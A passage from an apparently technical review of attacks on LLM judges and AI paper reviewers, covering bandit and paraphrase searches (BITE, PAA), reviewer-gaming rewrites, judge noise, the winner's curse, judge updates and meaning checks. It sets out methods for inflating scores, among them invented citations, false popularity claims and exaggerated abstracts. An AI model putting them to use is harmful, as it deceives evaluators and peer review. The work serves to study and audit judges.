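To test whether answers optimised for one judge also worked on others, they submitted the final answers from successful attacks on a source judge to a target judge and counted how many also scored higher than the original there. Success rates were low for most pairs of judges and depended on which judge was the source and which was the target. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest target. Answers optimised for other judges transferred poorly to Qwen3, but those optimised for Qwen3 transferred well to other judges.

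Yang and colleagues suggest that other developers may have trained their models on text from Qwen3, and that those models picked up its preferences, but they offer no evidence about the training data. The judges' starting scores could also affect the pattern, since a target that already gives the original answer a 9 can't give the edited one a higher score. Poor transfer doesn't show that Qwen3 is a robust judge, because BITE's direct attacks raised its scores more than any other judge's.

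The test has no proper baseline either. The paper lists the source judge's success rate as 100%, because only answers that had succeeded with that judge were selected. If the source judge scored the same answers again, some would probably fail, because a lucky first score helped to select them. Without the success rate from a second scoring, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from differences between judges. The test also transfers finished answers, not the bandit's estimates of which edits work. Estimates from one judge would still help a search on another if both rewarded markdown and emoji, even though the two might disagree about a particular answer.

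### A language model in place of the bandit

Unlike LinUCB, a language model can read the earlier versions and look for what the successful ones have in common. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) uses this idea in a search called PAA and tests it on AI reviewers of scientific papers.

PAA changes only a paper's abstract. An attacking model first writes eight paraphrases, and an AI reviewer scores the paper with each one. PAA then gives the attacking model these paraphrases and their scores, and the model writes eight new ones intended to score higher. PAA repeats this for 32 steps. During these steps, the reviewer scores each version eight times and PAA uses the average, which makes a lucky score less likely to mislead the search and lets it detect gains of less than a point. PAA also discards paraphrases that an automatic check finds too different from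 the original or too unnatural.

The 32 steps use 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 score queries per paper, almost 80 times as many as a BITE search in pointwise mode. Kaneko used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4 as reviewers, and the same three models plus OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as attackers. The reviewers followed the review forms of five conferences, with 128 rejected papers for each. All the papers started with an AI score below half the maximum, so their scores had a lot of room to rise.

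For comparison, Kaneko generated the same number of paraphrases without showing the attacking model any scores. The table gives average results for four conferences. The range for PAA covers the different attacking models.

| Review form | Scale | Original | Paraphrases without feedback | PAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 1 to 6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 to 4.8 |
| ICML | 1 to 5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 to 3.7 |
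| ICLR | 0 to 10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 to 6.4 |
| AAAI | 1 to 8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 to 5.7 |

On the fifth form, from ACL, PAA raised the average from 2.1 to between 2.8 and 3.8 on a five-point scale. According to the study's text, the attacking model did better with the full paper than with the abstract alone, but the labels on the results imply the opposite.

Paraphrasing without feedback achieved only 8% to 40% of PAA's lift, far below the 87% to 98% for random choice in BITE. One reason is that BITE's random version removes only the bandit. It still uses scores to decide which answers stay in the pool and which one to return. Kaneko's control removes the examples that guide each new paraphrase, and the paper doesn't explain how it chose the final paraphrase from the control's attempts. Another reason is that BITE's eight edits already contain much of what researchers know about what raises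 judges' scores, whereas a request to paraphrase gives the model no such information, so it has more to learn from the scores.

Kaneko's results therefore show that feedback helps in this setting, but not whether a language model uses it better than a bandit would. A direct test would give both methods the same edits and the same number of queries. Another useful control would shuffle the scores among the example paraphrases. If PAA did just as well with shuffled scores, the attacking model would not be learning from the scores.

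PAA's paraphrases seem to have transferred better than BITE's answers. The original papers averaged 2.7 across the conferences. The paraphrased versions averaged between 4.2 and 4.5 with the reviewer that PAA had optimised against and between 3.2 and 3.8 with a different reviewer, so between 31% and 61% of the increase remained. The PAA and BITE papers measure transfer differently, but averaging eight scores should help PAA find paraphrases whose higher scores aren't just luck.

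### Tests on newer reviewers

Newer models still have this problem, although the tests so far use simpler methods than BITE. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model each paper's source and first AI review and asked for a single rewrite, with no search. With GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as reviewers, the average score of 60 papers rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some rewrites added interpretations that the papers' results didn't support, so not all of the gain came from style.

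Adding a search gave larger gains on some papers. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the abstract and used Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini as reviewers. In each of five rounds, their method usually produced four new abstracts, averaged six reviews of each, and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. The method did not use a bandit or show the rewriting model earlier scores.

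They tried three strategies on 80 rejected conference papers: a close paraphrase, a new abstract based on a summary of the paper, and an abstract that exaggerated the paper's claims. They counted a success only if eight reviews after the change were significantly better than eight before it. At least one strategy succeeded on about 38% of the papers. Three independent tests at the 5% level would produce a success on up to 14% of papers by chance, so most of these successes are probably real. Among the successes, the average gain on a ten-point scale was 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. These figures include the exaggerated abstracts, which are not meaning-preserving edits.

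A larger budget helped on one paper where the original search had found no significant improvement. With about 17 times as much computation, the search added roughly one point to an earlier gain of half a point. This single case suggests that more queries can sometimes raise a score by more than the roughly 0.1 points BITE gained from its bandit.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) shows more clearly how much the choice of edit matters. Li, Wang and colleagues rewrote 120 conference submissions in six rhetorical ways, such as emphasising the evidence or claiming more novelty, and also in the opposite directions. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reviewed them. Emphasising the evidence raised the overall score the most, by 0.29 points on average, while more sophisticated vocabulary and syntax raised it by only 0.02. The average gain across all six was 0.16.

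With only one attempt, choosing the best of these edits would therefore gain almost twice as much as choosing at random. The advantage should shrink quickly with more attempts, because in 25 rounds a random search would try each of six edits about four times and could keep whichever version scored best. A bandit is most useful when a search has enough attempts to learn from but too few to try each edit several times.

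The same experiment also tested whether feedback helps. Some rewriting models saw a review of the paper before their final pass, while others made a second pass without one. The review did not consistently raise scores, and gains diminished after the second pass in both cases. The choice of rewriting model mattered more. When Li and colleagues asked for all six changes at once, Opus 4.8 raised scores substantially and GPT-5.5 hardly at all. In BITE, by contrast, changing the helper model made little difference, perhaps because adding emoji to a short answer is much easier than reworking a full scientific paper.

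## Repeated scoring: judge noise and judge updates

Some of the rise in any of these scores is due to chance. A judge can score the same text differently because its output is partly random, or because its provider has replaced the model or changed its prompt. Random output alone leaves a judge stationary, meaning that the distribution of scores for each text stays the same. But BITE turns random errors into systematic ones by reusing old scores. An update to the model or prompt breaks the stationarity assumption.

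### How much a fixed judge's scores vary

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so repeating a question should give the same answer.

Even at temperature zero, a judge often gives different verdicts on the same comparison. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four judges at that setting on Google's cloud platform. Each judge compared the same answers from ten models with a fixed reference, ten times over. The table gives the flip rate, the chance that two runs disagree about the same comparison.

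| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Ayyagari did not isolate the causes. One suspected cause is rounding error, which can depend on what other requests the server is handling. The true rates may be higher, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored response instead of running the judge again.

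Most comparisons gave the same result in every run. With Gemini, 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons changed at least once, and in those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These are probably the close calls. BITE's pairwise searches start with answers that mostly lose and push them towards winning, so many answers must become close calls along the way. The flip rate for ordinary comparisons may therefore understate the noise in a search.

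In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small OpenAI judges on 29 tasks, each with two good answers. The study's flip rate is the share of repeats that differ from the most common verdict. Lowering the temperature from one to zero reduced it from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini. This measure gives smaller numbers than Ayyagari's. For example, if 10% of verdicts are in the minority, two runs disagree 18% of the time. However, Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats, so some flips may come from a preference for one position.

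Pointwise scores vary too. When Yagubyan's judges scored the same answer repeatedly at temperature one, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 on a ten-point scale.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested more judges than either of these studies. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, then had twelve judges score 977 Portuguese essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Repeated scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of this variance, depending on the judge.

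Repeated scoring made the scores more stable but not accurate. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than two trained raters were from each other. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the general reason: averaging removes independent errors but keeps those that the scores share. If a judge gives a bonus for emoji, every repeated score includes it. Averaging therefore helps an auditor measure that bonus with less random noise.

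### The winner's curse

Suppose a search produces *N* versions that are all equally good. Let μ be their true score, meaning the average that this judge would give over many repeats. The score for version *i* is μ + σ*Z*ᵢ, where σ is the size of the noise and *Z*ᵢ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The version with the luckiest draw wins, and its expected score is

$$\mu + \sigma m_N, \qquad m_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz.$$

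φ is the normal density, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw falls below *z*. The integral covers every case in which one of the *N* draws lands at *z* and the other *N* − 1 fall below it. For 25 versions, *m*_N is 1.965, so noise of 0.5 points makes the winning score about 0.98 points too high on average, even though all the versions are equally good.

This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, as *m*_N rises only from 1.42 for eight versions to 2.51 for a hundred.

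The next table applies the formula to the measured noise, after rescaling it to BITE's scale from 1 to 9.

| Judges | Temperature | Noise (points) | Expected excess, best of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Twelve essay judges | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 0.53 | 1.05 |

These are rough figures. Judges mostly give whole numbers, and a score near the top of the scale has little room for good luck.

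Pairwise verdicts have the same problem. If each of 25 versions would beat the reference in only 10% of runs, at least one will win its single comparison 93% of the time. Requiring a win in both orders lowers this to 22%, if the two verdicts are independent.

The curse inflates BITE's lift over the unedited answer much more than its lead over random search. The unedited answer has only one score, whose error averages out to zero, so the whole 0.98 points ends up in the reported lift. A random search with the same budget also reports its best score, which is too high by a similar amount, so most of the error cancels when we subtract one result from the other.

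### When the versions differ in quality

Real versions are not equally good, and Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that allows for this. They studied systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the rewrite that scores best on a small set of tasks. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the expected excess is

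$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\,m_N + E[c],$$

where *c* is an error that affects every version's measured gain equally. Arbuzov reaches the same first term by a different route.

With 25 versions and noise of 0.5 points, the first term falls from 0.98 to 0.69 when *s* is 0.5, and to 0.44 when *s* is 1. The more the versions' noise-free scores differ, the more often the winner has the highest one.

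In BITE, *c* comes from the original answer's score. If that score was too low by chance, every edited version seems to gain more than it did. This error averages to zero over many questions, unless the study chose its answers for their low scores. Kaneko's test of paper reviewers used only papers that first scored below half the maximum, so its score gains could include some of this error unless the papers were scored again before the search.

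The formula also shows that the winner's curse can bias the comparison with random choice. Suppose the bandit favours a few edits, so that its versions have a spread of 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 for random choice. Its winner's curse is then 0.77 points, compared with 0.69 for random choice, which inflates the bandit's lead by about 0.07. That is large enough to matter, because BITE led random choice by only 0.04 to 0.12 points in pointwise mode. But the error could also shrink the lead, so it doesn't explain it.

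Yang and colleagues don't report the judges' temperature, so the noise in their experiments is unknown, but their baselines give some indication of its size. If noise were 0.5 points and scores had no upper limit, the best of 25 generic rewrites should beat a single rewrite by about a point through luck alone, as long as later rewrites were no worse. The actual gap in the pointwise tests was only 0.19 to 0.85 points, so either the noise was smaller than 0.5 points or the score limit of 9 hid much of its effect. Either way, the winner's curse probably accounts for less than half of BITE's pointwise lift of more than two points. But it could account for most or all of the gap between the best of 25 generic rewrites and a single one.

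Hu and Tang measured the curse by testing the chosen instructions on 600 tasks not used in the selection. When the selection used 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the new tasks. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The noise here comes from the small number of tasks rather than from a random judge, but selection inflates the score in the same way. For the first rewrites that each system accepted with 16 tasks, a version of their model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. In some individual settings, however, the prediction was off by four to six points.

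One preregistered test found no winner's curse. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, put 40 research proposals through six rounds of revision with a judge and then scored them again. The scores from the loop were no higher than the new ones (difference −0.075, interval −0.300 to +0.150). Six rounds leave less room for selection than BITE's 25, so this result is weaker evidence about BITE than about short loops.

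### Lucky parents make later edits look worse

The winner's curse affects what BITE reports at the end. A related error affects what it learns along the way.

BITE rewards an edit with the new version's score minus the parent's stored score. Each of those scores contains some luck, so the reward is

$$r = (\text{true gain}) + \varepsilon_{\text{new}} - \varepsilon_{\text{parent}}.$$

The new version's error, ε_new, averages zero, but the parent's error averages above zero. This is because the pool keeps the three versions with the highest scores, so versions whose scores were raised by noise are more likely to stay. An edit of such a parent has to make up for the parent's error before it can earn any reward.

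Suppose again that all versions are equally good and the noise is 0.5 points. For the first three rounds the pool holds every version so far, so there is no bias. By round 4 it holds the best three of four, and the average parent's stored score is 0.17 points too high. That bias grows to 0.53 points by round 10 and 0.79 by round 25. In round 10, an edit that doesn't affect quality therefore seems to lower the score by about half a point, and an edit that truly raises it by half a point seems to have no effect. The bias is smaller when the versions differ in quality, for the same reason as before.

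The timing of an edit now affects how the search rates it. With a constant context and an exploration weight of 1, an edit that does nothing has an average index of 0.71 after a single try in the first three rounds, but 0.44 if that try comes in round 10. LinUCB can't correct for this because the context doesn't include the round or the parent's score.

The bias also breaks an assumption of Yang and colleagues' regret theorem, that the noise in each reward averages zero given everything that happened before the round. The parent's error dates from an earlier round, and the pool has already selected for it, so its average given the past is above zero. The proof could instead count this error as misspecification, which can follow any pattern, but that would increase a bound that is already too large to be useful.

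Parents with lucky scores can also block better versions. A version with a true score of 7 that gets a lucky 8 stays in the pool, while one with a true score of 7.5 that gets an unlucky 7 may drop out. Hu and Tang call a similar effect lock-in, where the current instructions' lucky score acts as a hidden threshold that every new rewrite must beat. In their experiments with 16 tasks, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an earlier winner were 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points their model predicted without lock-in. The smaller gap is consistent with lock-in, but they didn't isolate the cause.

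### Fresh scores and their cost

Scoring the parent again in the same round and subtracting the fresh score corrects for parents that were chosen because of a lucky score. The fresh score was not used to choose the parent, so its error averages zero given the past, as the theorem requires. The search can still rank versions in the pool by the average of all their scores, as long as the reward uses only the new ones.

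This would nearly double the number of score queries BITE needs, from 26 to 51 in pointwise mode and from 52 to 102 in pairwise mode. With a limit of 26 queries, it would have only 12 rounds to test eight edits. An auditor who applies every edit to the original answer avoids the extra queries, because the error in the original's score affects every reward equally and doesn't change which edit looks best.

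The final result also needs fresh scores, but few are needed per question when the aim is an average over many questions. With noise of 0.5 points and 400 questions, one new score for each original and each final answer would give the average lift with a standard error of about 0.035 points from judge noise. That takes 800 queries, compared with 10,400 for the searches. Rescoring the random search's final answers would take another 400 queries and make the comparison precise enough to detect a lead of 0.1 points.

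A single answer needs many more scores, because ten new ones for each version still leave a standard error of 0.22 points. Hu and Tang found the same pattern when they tested the first and last instructions on 64 unused tasks. This removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about six percentage points.

Fresh scores don't give a fair estimate of the winner's score if they also help to choose the winner. Suppose a tester scores each of the three versions in the final pool five more times and picks the one with the highest average. If the versions are equally good, the winning average is about 0.19 points too high. The tester would have to score the chosen version again, along with the original. Five scores for each would bring the total to 25 extra queries, about as many as the search used.

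Yang and colleagues don't mention rescoring parents or final answers. In their direct comparison of final answers, BITE led random choice by 0.105 points. If that comparison used new scores, the lead is free of the winner's curse.

Rescoring can't remove errors that a judge repeats every time. In Sunkavalli's essay study, individual judges' stable reactions to particular essays accounted for 14.3% of the variance in scores, nearly twice the 7.8% that came from random variation between repeats. A search will select versions that happen to suit its judge, and the same judge will score them highly again. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this, because a deterministic judge might still give a 7 to one wording and an 8 to another that means the same. The search will find the higher-scoring wording, and the gain is real for that judge, but a different judge may not reproduce it.

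### When the judge itself changes

Providers regularly replace the models behind their services, and a new version can grade very differently. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of related models on the Portuguese essays, and the average score shifted in all five, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. The largest shift came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, which graded more harshly. A shift of that size would be about one point on BITE's scale.

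Zhang and Yang show that an average can miss the most important changes. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning proposals, and each pair changed in a different way:

| Change of version | Main effect | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient throughout | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | 39% |
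| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | 59% |

Much of the 59% is noise, so it overstates the effect of the Mistral update. Scoring the proposals twice with the same Mistral version also replaced many of the top 30%, and the update added only about 14 percentage points. The Gemma update had a larger effect, adding 35 points, while the Qwen update added 12. When most proposals have the same score, small chance differences determine which ones reach the top 30%.

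The new Mistral version's scores had stopped varying, but it still wrote specific comments about each proposal and found more defects in the flawed ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the variation. On a set of code reviews, the same version's scores still distinguished good from bad.

If a judge becomes more lenient by the same amount for every text, the shift cancels out as long as the same version of the judge scores both the parent and the edited text. A change like Gemma's could change which edits raise the score, so the bandit's old estimates would be misleading. With a judge like the new Mistral, almost every edit would earn zero, so the bandit would have almost nothing to learn from.

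Because BITE stores scores, even a uniform shift in the judge's scoring harms the search. Suppose the judge becomes one point harsher halfway through. BITE then subtracts the parent's old, lenient score from each new version's harsher one. Edits that have no real effect appear to lose a point, new versions rarely enter the pool, and the search may return an old score that the current judge would not give. If the judge becomes more lenient instead, almost any edit appears to raise the score. Scoring the parent again corrects the rewards in both cases, but the pool and the final answer also need current scores.

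The judge is unlikely to be updated during one short search. An update is more likely when a study scores its original answers one month and its edited answers the next, or when an attacker learns about a shared peer-review judge over several rounds of submissions.

### Telling a changed judge from changed text

Rewards can fall even when the judge hasn't changed, for example because scores are already near the top of the scale and edits can't raise them much further. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) solves a similar problem for companies that use a judge to monitor a product. When the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

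Li's method uses a fixed set of texts with human scores, called anchors. The current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. Because the anchors and their human scores never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores can come only from a change in the judge.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. It starts with a wealth of 1. After each anchor, it multiplies this wealth by

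$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g),$$

where *g* is the latest gap on a scale from 0 to 1, *g*₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the new score arrives. This version bets that the judge has become harsher, and a second one with the opposite sign bets that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, neither bet makes money on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40, so an alarm at that level keeps the total risk of a false alarm from the two bets below 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

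A separate test monitors the product's scores. If only that test raises an alarm, the method attributes the alarm to the product. If the anchor test also raises an alarm, either earlier or within a set period afterwards, the method attributes the product alarm to the judge.

Li tried the method on two real changes. It detected the replacement of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. A common alternative is to run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new score. That approach raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each test is another chance for one.

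For a bandit search, the anchors should include edited answers as well as plain ones. An update might remove a judge's preference for emoji without changing its scores for plain text, and plain anchors can't detect that change. Zhang and Yang found that anchors can also give a wrong estimate of how much scores have shifted. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, scores became stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchor proposals but by 0.73 on the full set.

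Checking for an update takes about as many judge calls as a search, or more. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge would usually detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest needed about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls to identify what kind of change has occurred. It therefore makes sense to run the check between batches of searches rather than during each search.

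### Bandits that forget

Researchers have also designed bandits for rewards that change over time. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last *w* rounds. If *n*_b is the number of times it used edit *b* in that window and *r̄*_b is the average reward of those uses, the index is

$$\bar r_b + k\sqrt{\frac{\ln \min(t,w)}{n_b}},$$

where *k* sets the amount of exploration. Discounted UCB forgets gradually instead. It multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in each new round. When the rewards change abruptly *C* times and the user tunes the memory to suit, the regret of both methods grows roughly with √(*CT*).

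LinUCB has sliding-window and discounted versions too. Their regret depends on the path length *P*, the total distance the true coefficients move during the search. The first analyses gave a rate of *P*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and the number of dimensions. In 2021, Peng Zhao and Lijun Zhang showed that these proofs contained an error and that correcting it gives *P*^(1/4)*T*^(3/4) for the same algorithms. With *P* = 1 and *T* = 10,000 rounds, the rate rises from about 460 to 1,000.

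The faulty step assumed that multiplying a vector by a certain product of two matrices could never make it longer. This is true when the options' vectors are at right angles to one another, but not in general. In a BITE search with a constant context, the joint vectors for the eight edits are at right angles, so the error wouldn't matter. Both rates are still useless for 25 rounds because of the factors they leave out.

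Forgetting old results helps little in a short search because there are few of them. With eight edits and a window of seven rounds, at least one edit always has no result in the window, so sliding-window UCB would only cycle through the edits. A window of 12 rounds holds one and a half results per edit on average. Discounting with γ = 0.9 leaves the equivalent of at most ten rounds of data.

After a judge update, discarding old data removes outdated rewards but makes the average noisier. Suppose the noise in each score is 0.5 points, BITE has tried an edit three times, and the judge changed halfway through. Using only the newer half of the data doubles the variance, so it is more accurate than keeping everything only if the update changed the edit's true gain by more than about 0.8 points.

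If BITE instead kept its estimates from one question to the next, it would have about 1,250 results per edit after 400 searches. Forgetting the older half would then help once an edit's gain had changed by just 0.04 points. Even so, gradual forgetting discards useful data during the long periods when nothing changes. A bandit that kept all its data until the anchors indicated a change, and then started again, would lose less.

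## Do the edits keep the meaning?

Scoring an answer again can confirm that a judge really gives the edited version a higher score. But the higher score is a fault in the judge only if the content stayed the same and the new style is no better for the reader. Three of BITE's eight edits change the content by design, and Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the new style was better for the reader.

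### What each edit changes

To check the first condition, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate how similar in meaning answers were before and after each kind of edit, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Edit | What the helper model does | GPT-5 similarity |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | Sorts the content into labelled fields | 1.000 |
| Longer | Adds redundant sentences | 1.000 |
| Markdown | Adds one or two kinds of formatting | 0.991 |
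| Emoji | Adds an emoji | 0.986 |
| Irrelevant detail | Works in a loosely related fact | 0.950 |
| Popular opinion | Claims that others agree or rated the answer highly | 0.940 |
| Cheerful tone | Rewrites the answer in a cheerful voice | 0.887 |
| Citation | Adds a reference to an invented book | 0.717 |

The first four mostly keep the meaning, though each needs checking. The JSON edit keeps only what the helper picks out, so it can lose the "because" or "unless" that connects two facts. The markdown edit may use strikethrough, which readers take to mean that the writer has withdrawn the words. A cheerful tone is more likely to change the meaning. In the paper's example of this bias, a summary of trial results calls the trial "a wonderful success", which is a stronger claim than a neutral summary would make.

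The citation, popular-opinion and irrelevant-detail edits add content. The invented citation is false, but a judge that can't look up the book has some reason to prefer an answer with a source. A higher score then shows that the judge is easy to deceive, rather than that it prefers a style. The popularity claim is also invented, and when it mentions earlier evaluators it is effectively a message to the judge. The irrelevant detail may be true, but it makes the answer less direct, so the score should, if anything, fall. A rise is therefore a fault in the judge, even though the content changed.

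Yang and colleagues excluded some known weaknesses of judges, such as overlooking logical fallacies, because BITE was supposed to strictly preserve an answer's meaning and logic. By that standard, they should have excluded the invented citation too.

The BITE paper doesn't report how many of its final answers contain added content, but most of them could. If a search used the eight kinds of edit equally often, then after three edits an answer would have a 76% chance of having had at least one of the three kinds that add content. After five edits the chance would be 90%, although a later edit might remove the addition. The reported lifts therefore combine the effects of style, false claims and padding.

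### What the similarity scores can detect

GPT-5's similarity ratings are an odd guide to which edits are harmless. GPT-5 gave a false claim about other evaluators a higher rating than a cheerful tone. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested the kind of check that Yang and colleagues used and found that language models can miss a change in meaning when the surrounding words also change.

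Kaliutau took 80 short passages and changed one qualifier in each, for example "often" to "always". Four models judged whether the altered passage kept the original's meaning. In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, a language model reworded everything except the altered sentence. In a third, the judges saw the same reworded passages with a short checklist for comparing facts, qualifiers, frequencies and causal claims. The table shows the share of altered passages that each model wrongly approved.

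| Model | Only the qualifier changed | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

At least one of these errors apparently came from a looser standard of equivalence rather than inattention. DeepSeek approved a reworded passage and described the change from "often" to "always" as minor. The checklist made the standard stricter.

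Kaliutau didn't test GPT-5 and asked for a yes or no instead of a rating, so these figures aren't error rates for BITE's check. But they show that a high similarity rating is weak evidence that an edit kept the meaning until someone has tested the rater on known changes.

Yang and colleagues' second check, the embedding similarity, is weaker. The embedding model learned to ignore much of the style, and it doesn't process the end of a long answer, where the invented citation goes. The similarity also changes little when a small insertion reverses a claim. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that, with another embedding model, two long sentences that differed by two harmless words had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and that negating one of them raised it to 0.98. One altered sentence in a full answer would usually affect the similarity even less.

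Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in a working system that used embeddings to check whether rewritten instructions kept their meaning. The system caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. All 56 scored at least 0.83 for similarity, and one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. Faithful rewrites scored from 0.87 to 0.99, so no threshold could have separated the two groups well. Some embedding models did much better when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The tests were small and used short texts, but they suggest that BITE's average similarity of 0.91 or 0.92 is compatible with serious changes in meaning.

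BITE's own baselines also suggest that embedding similarity is an unreliable measure of whether an edit keeps the meaning. On Arena-Hard, a single rewrite for clarity had an average similarity of 0.87 to the original, compared with 0.91 for BITE, even though the clarity rewrite was told to add no facts and BITE could add invented ones. The embedding probably penalised the clarity rewrite for using different words.

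Agreement between the two checks wouldn't add much confidence either. In *perturber* (2026), which tests a service for making meaning-preserving edits, embedding similarity correlated with a language model's verdicts on meaning, so it added little information. The study instead paired the verdicts with edit distance, which measures how much the text changed. This helps catch near-identical copies, which would pass a check on meaning alone.

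### Small changes over many edits

GPT-5 rated single edits, but BITE's final answer can result from many. Suppose the embeddings of the text before and after each edit have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If each edit moves the embedding in an unrelated direction, the expected similarity to the original after five edits is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If all five move it in the same direction, the similarity falls to about zero. A high score for every edit therefore does not usefully limit the total change.

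Yang and colleagues compared the original and final answers, but only with the embedding. Asking GPT-5 to compare them as well would have been a simple improvement.

How much meaning drifts depends on the task and the model. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes chains in which models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The texts quickly moved away from the originals in both wording and meaning. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), rewrites made claims sound more certain, and the distortion grew over five rounds. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that most models' paraphrases stayed about equally similar to the original after an initial drop. Similarity scores can stay stable even when a qualifier changes, so this is stronger evidence that paraphrases keep a text's topic than that they keep its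 exact claims.

Telling a language model to change as little as possible doesn't ensure that it keeps the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), even a language model's minimal edits moved the embeddings of student essays further than human revisions did, and mostly in one direction. If successive edits to a text also move its embedding in the same direction, the shifts will add up.

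Because a search keeps the highest-scoring versions, the edits behind a winning answer are more likely than average to have changed its content. If the helper happens to correct a mistake or add a useful fact while adding markdown, the judge should raise the score, and the search will probably keep that version. Ratings of ordinary edits can't rule out such changes, so someone has to check the winning answers themselves.

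### Is the new style better for readers?

Even if an edit perfectly preserved meaning, one could still object that better formatting makes a better answer. The human test in *Judging the Judges* addresses this objection most directly so far, but it is limited. Its two annotators, one of whom was the study's author, chose markdown over plain prose in 63% and 50% of the pairs. The average of 57% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Four of the five judges chose markdown more often than the top of that range, though one exceeded it only slightly.

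The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, so their choices seem to have been close to random. A third volunteer picked the first answer every time, and the study excluded those responses.

How often a judge chooses markdown also doesn't show how strong its preference is. If markdown made every answer slightly easier to read, a consistent judge could correctly choose it every time, while people would be split because the difference was so small. The judges' preference was strongest for mathematics, factual questions and code, where headings and lists are most likely to help, and weakest for creative writing. According to the study, some of the preference for markdown in technical answers may be justified.

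*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates the size of the benefit from a much larger set of human choices, about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It estimates the value of each feature while holding the other measured features and an AI judge's accuracy score fixed. One standard deviation more headers, list items or bold passages raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to at most about 52%. Emoji helped slightly on average, but 46% of users disliked them.

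These results suggest that a judge should give little credit for formatting alone. They are less direct evidence than a test on rewritten answers, because answers with more headers may also differ in ways that the model doesn't capture. Tastes also vary, so no single bonus for markdown or emoji would suit everyone.

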